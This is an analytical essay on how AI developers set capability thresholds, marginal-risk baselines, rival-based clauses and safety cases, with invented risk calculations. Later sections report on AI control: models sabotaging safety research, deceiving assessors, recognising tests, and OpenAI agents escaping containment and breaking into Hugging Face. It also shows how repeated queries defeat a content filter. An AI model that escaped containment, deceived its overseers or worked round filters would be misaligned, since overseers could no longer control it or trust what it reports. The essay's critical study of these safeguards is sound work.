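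The High level for self-improvement is the only one that OpenAI justifies mainly by timing. OpenAI wants a warning well before the Critical level, because by then it will need to have invested heavily in safety research and security. This is a reason for choosing a particular level, not just a description of a danger, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had estimated how long the investments would take and how soon Critical might follow High.

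A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if progress from one generation to the next takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the company could sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example is progressing from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, in four weeks. The company argues that its oversight methods might no longer detect and limit new risks at that pace. But it does not show that these methods would work at four times the 2024 pace and fail at five times.

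Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refers to AI doubling the rate of progress in its threshold for AI research, and published a clearer definition in April 2026. Both companies worry about a dangerous acceleration, but Anthropic uses a factor of two and the other company a factor of five. They may measure progress differently, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. A company could derive such a figure from the speed of its safety work. For instance, if its testers need eight weeks to examine each new generation of models, they would fall behind if generations arrived less than eight weeks apart.

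Thresholds based on the rate of progress also fit badly with the main argument for limiting capabilities. Nobody can test before release, or even before internal use, whether a model will speed up research for several months. OpenAI recognises this by calling the fivefold acceleration a lagging indicator, and it adds a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Testers could look for such an agent in advance, but they would first have to agree on what counts as superhuman research.

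### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's automated tests do have numerical pass marks, called "indicative thresholds", which are chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company does not discuss the details of its tests in the framework. Readers therefore cannot check how a pass mark relates to a threat, such as whether a model with a given score in biology would enable a novice to make a weapon.

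OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, combines the scores with other evidence to reach a "holistic judgment", so a high score does not settle the matter either. The group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. This process lets the group ignore a score from a faulty test. It also means that outsiders cannot use the threshold or the pass mark to predict what OpenAI will do.

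The Critical level had a more basic gap because, in 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. It promised to halt further development until it had done so, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September 2026, it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing version and described the safeguards in a separate post. A threshold set years ahead can thus serve as a warning even if the developer has not yet specified how it will respond.

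### One ability, two levels of harm

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document with thresholds, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). The company acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

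The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In the older document, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer economic threshold is therefore at least 100 times lower, and the casualty threshold is about 40 times lower if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

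The capability thresholds hardly change between the two documents. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 in the newer document and High in the older one both describe meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Tier 3 repeats the description of Critical almost word for word. The cybersecurity tiers closely match High and Critical, except that Tier 2 mentions substantial help to small organisations.

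If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the amount of harm, the newer document would probably set lower ones. An attack that kills 50 people is generally easier to carry out than one that kills thousands, so a less capable model might be enough to help with it. The threshold for novices may be strict enough for both definitions of harm, and therefore stricter than the older one requires, or it may suit the older definition and be too loose for the newer one. OpenAI could compensate by requiring stronger safeguards under the newer document, but it does not say how much stronger they would have to be.

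The newer document also weakens the argument that probabilities cannot be estimated. In it, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control over AI. It considers both when deciding whether to accept the residual risk, and adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

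A safety margin is the distance between an estimate and a limit, and OpenAI publishes no limit on the probability of harm. Estimates of that probability may be too uncertain to be the only basis for a release decision, as the Frontier Model Forum argues. But a company that already makes such estimates could publish their range and explain why it found the risk acceptable. OpenAI promises to document such a justification for each model, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

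### Thresholds at other companies

Anthropic's thresholds have changed more often than OpenAI's. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reproduces the company's announcement of an earlier version, describes one threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for AI that can independently do complex research. Anthropic justified the research threshold much as OpenAI does, on the grounds that development might outpace its ability to address new risks. It has since rewritten the policy, which now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

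The CB-2 threshold concerns the development of novel weapons. It used to cover models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic says the new wording clarifies the threshold without changing its substance.

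That may be true of how Anthropic applied the threshold in practice. On a plain reading, however, the new version is harder to reach. A model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace the best specialists in the world. The new wording is more specific, though, since testers can compare a model with leading specialists more easily than they can decide whether it has "assisted" a team. If Anthropic had stated the risk that CB-2 was meant to prevent, outsiders could judge whether both versions prevented it equally well.

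Meta uses an outcome-based approach, which the Frontier Model Forum described in June 2025. The company first names catastrophic outcomes, then works out threat scenarios that could lead to them and identifies the capabilities essential to each scenario. For example, PhD-level proficiency in biology is one such capability in a scenario about biological weapons. Meta then classifies the model's risk as moderate, high or critical according to its potential to enable the scenario in the planned form of release.

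A model's risk depends heavily on how the developer releases it. A company can monitor people who use a model on its own servers and cut off anyone who seems to be planning an attack. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. Meta's method, unlike a threshold based on capability alone, can therefore assign different levels of risk to the same model depending on how the company intends to release it.

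Meta's scenarios also make it easier to see why a particular ability matters. But a scenario shows that harm could happen, not how often it would. According to the Forum's earlier brief, such assessments aim to find out whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario. Read strictly, this criterion would exclude a model that made an existing type of attack ten times as likely to succeed, because a few attackers could have managed without it.

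Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." As of June 2025, Google said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards lose much of their value to society if only one developer applies them. This reasoning makes sense for security, for example, if a thief who fails at one company can steal an equally dangerous model from another. But this condition makes it hard to predict how much protection will apply at a given threshold.

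### Safeguards without a target

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, contains the most direct criticism of capability thresholds. They argue that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and neglect outside circumstances, such as who wants to carry out an attack. Safeguards then become hard to justify and calibrate because they have no direct link to a concrete accident or harm. Performance tests also reveal little about some risks, including those to fundamental rights.

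The invented cases below illustrate the problem of calibration. Four developers each have a threshold called "High" and a model that falls just short of it, so all four models go on sale without the safeguards that High would require. The added chance of success is the increase for each attempted attack, in percentage points.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Deaths per successful attack | Added expected deaths a year |
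|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 10 | 0.1 points | 50 | 0.5 |
| Chemical attack, looser reading of "meaningful help" | 10 | 0.5 points | 50 | 2.5 |
| Biological attack | 10 | 0.1 points | 5,000 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks on hospitals | 1,000 | 1 point | 2 | 20 |

The thresholds have the same label but permit between 0.5 and 50 added expected deaths a year. In the first two rows, the developers use the same words but disagree about how much help is meaningful, which makes a fivefold difference. The chemical attack in the first row and the biological attack in the third involve the same increase in an attacker's chance of success, but the permitted harm differs by a factor of 100.

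The cyberattacks in the last row together account for 40 times as many expected deaths as the chemical attack in the first row, but each one falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer that considers only the worst single event would overlook them.

If all four developers lowered their thresholds so that their models counted as High, and added safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk, expected deaths in the biological case would fall from 50 a year to 5. That is still ten times as many as in the first chemical case without safeguards. To reduce expected harm to the level of that chemical case, the biological safeguards would have to remove 99% of the risk. A rule that every High model must have "High" safeguards doesn't show how much more risk reduction the biological case needs.

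Developers use broad terms for how good the safeguards must be. According to the Forum's technical report, OpenAI asked in 2025 whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft asked whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Amazon was somewhat more specific, asking whether safeguards appropriately mitigate the risk, for instance by preventing malicious users from reliably obtaining the dangerous capability. Testers can check that condition, but safeguards could meet it and still let a user get dangerous help once in 50 attempts, which may be all the help he needs.

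### The developers' reply

Developers can answer much of this criticism by saying that a capability threshold is only the first part of their process. The Forum distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which trigger closer examination and stronger safeguards, from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which determine whether the company may go ahead. The decision to go ahead takes account of how well the safeguards work and how well society could withstand an attack. On this view, Ziosi and colleagues are criticising capability thresholds for not doing what the later assessment is meant to do.

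OpenAI's procedure supports the reply to some extent, because it ties safeguards to particular routes to harm. For each release that needs safeguards, the company lists the plausible ways severe harm could occur and matches safeguards to each. It also chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, sets a minimum level of effectiveness, and assesses the residual risk. It is unclear how OpenAI chooses this minimum, since the choice depends on how much residual risk the company is willing to accept.

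The developers' reply is weaker on likelihood. The Forum says an unlikely scenario can still be credible, and its catastrophic potential may justify including it in a framework. This is a good reason to examine unlikely disasters, but it is less helpful to a company deciding how much to spend on preventing each one. Developers respond that any figures would come largely from expert opinion and might look more precise than they are. In the invented cases, for example, expected deaths would be ten times as high if the true number of attempts were 100 a year instead of ten.

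This uncertainty affects comparisons between thresholds less than it affects the totals. The first chemical case and the biological case have the same number of attempts and the same added chance of success. If either estimate were wrong by the same factor in both cases, the biological threshold would still permit 100 times as much harm as the chemical one. A developer that distrusts every estimate of the yearly number of attacks could still check whether its thresholds are roughly consistent, if it has reason to think the errors are similar. It could then tighten the loosest ones, even before deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

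The answer to the criticism about rights and slower harms is that safety frameworks are narrow by design. The Forum describes them as a layer for the most severe risks, on top of companies' broader policies. This defence is fair as long as the broader policies contain their own risk criteria. A developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001, for example, would need criteria that cover rights and slower harms, and could not rely on its capability thresholds to supply them.

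## The comparative position: limit the risk a model adds

A capability threshold can require a company to withhold help that anyone could get elsewhere. Suppose a new model can explain how to make a known poison, but another model with the same ability has been free to download for a year. Extra safeguards on the new model would stop few poisoners and would inconvenience chemistry students. Under the comparative position, the company should limit how much its model adds to the risk people already face.

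### Why count only what a model adds

A developer cannot recall a rival's model or remove textbooks from libraries, so its decision to release or withhold a model affects only the risk that model adds. If the added risk is close to zero, withholding the model prevents almost no harm but still deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Some of them may switch to a rival that does less to detect misuse. The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of this argument. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", and OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be "net new" has the same purpose.

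Differences in risk are also easier to measure than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that a comparison can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. A trial could show that novices succeed twice as often with a model as with a search engine, even if nobody knows how many novices would attempt an attack. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI, similarly compares the two systems directly. Such organisations often can't tell how well the old process worked, because the outcomes emerge late or the data are incomplete.

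However, the trial would give only a ratio. To estimate how many deaths the model adds, analysts would still need the number of attempts and the success rate without the model.

The comparative position also suits some risks better than others. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It first uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate each step of an attack carried out without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control has no such baseline, so the added risk is the whole risk and the developer needs an absolute limit.

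### The transport precedent

European transport regulation includes a comparative principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Under GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The designer of a new railway signalling system, for example, would have to show that it is at least as safe overall as the best systems already in use.

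The GAMAB principle supports comparing new risks with existing ones, but AI developers apply the comparison differently. New railway signals usually replace old ones, so the total risk stays the same or falls. But a new AI model usually joins the models already on the market, and ten equally safe models may together pose more risk than one. GAMAB also permits no increase in risk, whereas AI developers generally accept a small one.

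The choice of comparison matters too. A railway must match the state of the art, but some AI developers compare themselves with rivals that have weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They note that similar reasoning is occasionally used in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

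### Choosing the baseline

Developers and testers use several baselines:

- **No AI.** Analysts estimate what people could do without any AI model.
- **Existing tools.** Studies of biological and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search. Microsoft's 2025 framework also counted open-weights models, which anyone can download.
- **A past date.** OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 for some thresholds.
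- **The company's previous model.** Britain's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version in 2024.
- **Rivals' models.** The company asks what its model adds to those that competitors have already released.

In the invented example below, ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 100 people. With the new model, each has a 2.2% chance of success, which gives 22 expected deaths a year. The developer allows a model to add at most five expected deaths a year. Each row shows the chance of success with the best tools the baseline includes.

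| Baseline | Chance of success at baseline | Expected deaths the new model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 12 | rejects |
| Tools of 2023 | 1.2% | 10 | rejects |
| Today's search engines and free models | 1.6% | 6 | rejects |
| The company's previous model | 1.8% | 4 | accepts |
| A rival's latest model | 2.0% | 2 | accepts |

The model, the attackers and the limit are the same in every row, so a developer that publishes its limit without its baseline tells the public little. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) found that developers' safety policies specify baselines inconsistently. The paper distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the already available models that enable the most risk.

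The last row gives the best estimate of what this one release would change, provided that attackers can use the rival's model for attacks. If the rival's safeguards blocked nearly all dangerous requests, attackers would have to use weaker tools. If those were the free models in the third row, for instance, the new model would add six expected deaths instead of two, and the developer would have to reject it. The baseline should therefore include a rival's model only to the extent that it helps attackers despite its safeguards.

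### Clauses about rivals

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. Some clauses allowed a company to relax its own requirements if a rival had a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

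OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. The clause may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

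Anthropic's original policy of 2023 allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. Version 2.2, published in May 2025 and since replaced, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise in the clause to remain safer than the rival.

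Google DeepMind narrowed its position in September 2025 by removing the statement that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on other developers. But it could still adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's 2025 framework went further by requiring that, for a model to reach the critical threshold, a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each make the same attack possible, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. A worker develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that its precautions would have made no difference,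 yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

To use a clause about rivals, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explains how a company would do this. Companies already find it hard to assess their own models, and they know much less about a competitor's, which may have safeguards that outsiders cannot see. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

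The total risk may rise even if the company gets the first two facts right. A terrorist may not know that the rival's model would help him, or may find it hard to run. He may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone. Accidents are a clearer case because they depend on how many people use a model. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company relaxes its safeguards to match, its users are now in danger too.

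OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could keep that promise by stopping 60%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that drop, and it depends on what OpenAI considers "meaningful". The least careful developer could still influence everyone else's safeguards, and Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could trigger a race to the bottom.

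Koessler and colleagues note that companies might count the risk from models they only expect competitors to build. Each company could then behave recklessly because it assumed the others would.

### How small steps accumulate

Safety standards can also decline without a defector. Suppose the tools and models in the table above arrived one after another. Each added between two and four expected deaths a year compared with the situation just before it, so each satisfied the limit of five, but together they added 12.

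Risk can grow faster when the limit is a percentage. If each release may add 10% to the risk left by the last, ten releases can raise the risk to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original. Six companies that each released two models a year could reach that point within a year. A developer whose model would raise the risk by 60% could also get around the limit by releasing it as five successive versions, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61.

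This calculation assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that nothing else reduces the risk. Better defences could offset some of the increase, and many models may add much less than 10%. But smaller increases mainly delay the problem. At 3% per release, the risk would reach about 2.6 times its original level after 32 releases.

Alaga and Chen warn that when developers use post-AI baselines, each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns of exponential growth in risk, although it accepts that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be useful. It objects most strongly to judging each open-weights release against the company's previous one. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members use marginal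 risk themselves, has called the problem "risk creep".

Some evidence suggests that dangerous capabilities are accumulating. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a forum post, reports that the highest score any model had reached on its risk index rose over a year by 31% for cyber offence and 38% for biological risks. The index does not measure the probability of harm, but these increases show how far a baseline that includes the newest models can move in a year.

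Another forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that one developer's share of the risk cannot be negligible if the total is large, because there are only three to ten frontier developers and each share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. This reasoning holds for small, independent risks. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total is about 3% and each accounts for about a third.

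A commenter on the post disputed this reasoning, and it does fail when the risks are large. If each developer had an 80% chance of causing disaster, the first would raise the total risk from zero to 80%, the second to 96% and the third to 99.2%, so the third would add only 3.2 percentage points. But this example strengthens the post's case against relying on marginal risk, because a developer that limited its added risk to five points could join the other two when disaster was already almost certain.

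### Fixed baselines and ceilings

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date, so that earlier releases cannot raise it. Another is to combine the marginal test with a ceiling on the total risk. The table shows which releases would be allowed under each of three rules, in a series where each release adds 10% to the yearly chance of an attack, starting from 0.02%.

| Release | Yearly chance of attack | At most 10% above the last release | At most double the original risk | Ceiling of 0.03% |
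|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.022% | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4th | 0.029% | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 5th | 0.032% | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 8th | 0.043% | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 10th | 0.052% | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The drawback of a fixed baseline grows with time. Once somebody has published a dangerous model's weights, nobody can take back every copy. A company that compares its next model with the tools of 2021 may have to withhold it even though attackers already have equivalent help. The comparison is still useful because it shows how far the total risk has risen and whether society needs better defences. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

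A ceiling on total risk also needs the marginal test, so that it blocks only models that add risk. It would also require an estimate of the risk from all developers together, which no company has the information to make alone.

The developers would then have to share the allowance. In the table, the first four releases use nearly all of it. A fifth company whose model added 5%, half as much as each of the others, would still push the total over the ceiling. It would have to wait until the risk fell or an earlier developer strengthened its safeguards.

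## The case-by-case position: argue for each model's safety as a whole

Anyone who sets a threshold or baseline must do so before knowing much about the models it will cover. Under the case-by-case position, the developer instead examines each model with its safeguards and uses, and sets out a full argument about the remaining risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with thresholds and prescribed safeguards, but since February 2026 it has relied mainly on published arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training.

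### The parts of a safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* notes that other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. A safety case starts with a claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It then gives evidence, such as test results and operating records, and an argument explaining why that evidence supports the claim. In a long case, the argument divides the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

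Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help a novice make a chemical weapon. The novice would need answers to five dangerous questions. As evidence, the developer reports that its filter stopped 99% of the dangerous requests that testers sent. It argues that the novice will almost certainly fail to get past the filter five times, because the chance of doing so is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

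This argument assumes that he asks each question only once. If he can send each one 100 times, his chance of getting at least one answer to a given question is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and his chance of getting all five is about 10%. The developer therefore also needs to claim that it bans people soon after their first blocked requests, and to show how quickly it does so. The argument also assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the novice finds a phrasing that always defeats the filter, he will get all five answers. A reviewer who saw only the 99% score could easily miss these assumptions, whereas a written argument lets the reviewer challenge them.

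### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The first version, published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" with lists of required controls. It also required Anthropic to test its models every three months, use 1% of computing power to draw out their full abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold.

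Anthropic found these rules hard to follow. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of other tests, and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. But precise rules make lapses easier to prove. Anyone with the dates can see that a test was three days late, while it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to make a strong argument.

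The second version, published that month, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a history of the changes, explains that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities did not fall into neat levels.

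Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future models | Controls or standards for each safety level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
| Effect of rivals | Anthropic would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever rivals did | Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone |
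| Halting | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on rivals, and freedom to pause in others |
| Improving safeguards | Requirements in the policy | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Published assessments | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards (from 2024) | Risk Reports every three to six months on the company's models as a whole |

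Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. First, it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards it will then need. Lists of controls for future models had also proved too rigid. Second, the public faces the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

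The difficulty of specifying tests and safeguards is a reason to replace lists of them with arguments, but it doesn't justify releasing a model when the argument fails. Anthropic could have dropped the lists and still promised not to release any model without a convincing case. It cites the concern about rivals to explain why it didn't make that promise.

Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a significant lead in building a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has such a lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a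 separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The policy therefore allows the comparative position but makes it harder for executives to use it on their own.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. The April changes included a clearer statement that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, and the May version reworded the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. In July, Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research for the second time in four months. The threshold is meant to cover runaway acceleration, so steady progress would not count, even if progress would have collapsed without AI tools. Anthropic admits that this idea has been hard to turn into a usable definition, which is fairly good evidence for its view that thresholds written years ahead are poorly suited to their purpose.

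The Roadmaps contain more concrete promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method, by 1 January 2027, for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters. The method had to match everything outside participants in its bug bounty programme could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters between April and September. Outsiders can hold a company to a goal like this, but a company can meet every goal on its Roadmap and still have too much risk left, because the goals measure its progress rather than the remaining risk.

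### From evidence to "very low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers four threats. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about, what its models can do and how they behave, and which safeguards it uses. It then rates the risk, considering both how much its own models add to it and how high it would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

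The chapter on sabotage concerns models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic first argues that its experience with earlier models and its training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals. It then reports that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, found no dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently. Since a deceptive model might have fooled the assessors, Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 lacks the ability to deceive them and can do little complex reasoning that they cannot see. Finally, it describes its monitoring and security and examines eight ways the model could cause harm, including hiding flaws in code and poisoning the training data of future models. It rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

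| Threat | Main grounds for the rating | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; limited ability to deceive; monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | The model is far from able to automate the work fully | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Strong knowledge, but filters, access controls and security | Very low but not negligible |
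| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model cannot yet help well-resourced teams enough | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the summary where it gives these ratings, Anthropic does not attach a probability to "low" or "very low" or explain how far apart they are, although its website says that Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. In the chapter on sabotage, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. That figure measures how serious the sabotage would be, but not how likely it is or how likely it may become before Anthropic stops.

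The missing definitions matter because Anthropic weighs the risks against the benefits. It concludes that, since the risks are low, its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do useful things. For a hypothetical attack that would kill ten million people, expected deaths are 100,000 a year if "very low" means a 1% chance a year, and ten a year if it means one in a million. Many benefits would justify ten expected deaths a year, but very few would justify 100,000.

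Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misaligned models more like a formal safety case, with eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 0.1% and 80% gets a 0.02% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail (0.001 × 0.2). A reader who takes them to mean 2% and 60% gets 0.8%, 40 times as high.

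Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating with four narrower claims, none of which it rates more strongly than "unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Two of the four claims rest on the company's experience with earlier models and on its alignment assessment of the current ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the experience and the assessment could be misleading for the same reason.

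The verbal ratings at least let readers see when Anthropic changes its assessment. In August it raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*. But readers cannot tell from the ratings whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

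### OpenAI's reviews before and after training

OpenAI published its proposal on 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped the environments meant to contain them. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its aspiration is for these documents to amount to safety cases, but it says new abilities bring complications that make it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

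*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. The case must cover how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the model's actions. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if it discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

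By November, OpenAI had published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and describes a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's aims, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model has wider access, its good behaviour and the controls on the surrounding system matter more. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them.

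This arrangement covers training and testing, which many capability thresholds miss. A model can do damage during these stages, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face, and a review before release would have come too late to prevent that.

OpenAI has since proposed combining safety cases with fixed limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants the industry to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. If a model was about to pass one of these limits, its developer would have to make the case that its safeguards were adequate before going ahead.

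These limits raise the difficulty of defining thresholds again. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Who decides that the argument is good enough?

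A safety case still needs a risk criterion. Anthropic recommends that developers show that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but "significantly" is as vague as the "meaningful" help in OpenAI's thresholds. A developer could fix this by stating a numerical limit in the main claim and arguing that the model stays below it. The developer would then be following the standards position and using the safety case to show compliance.

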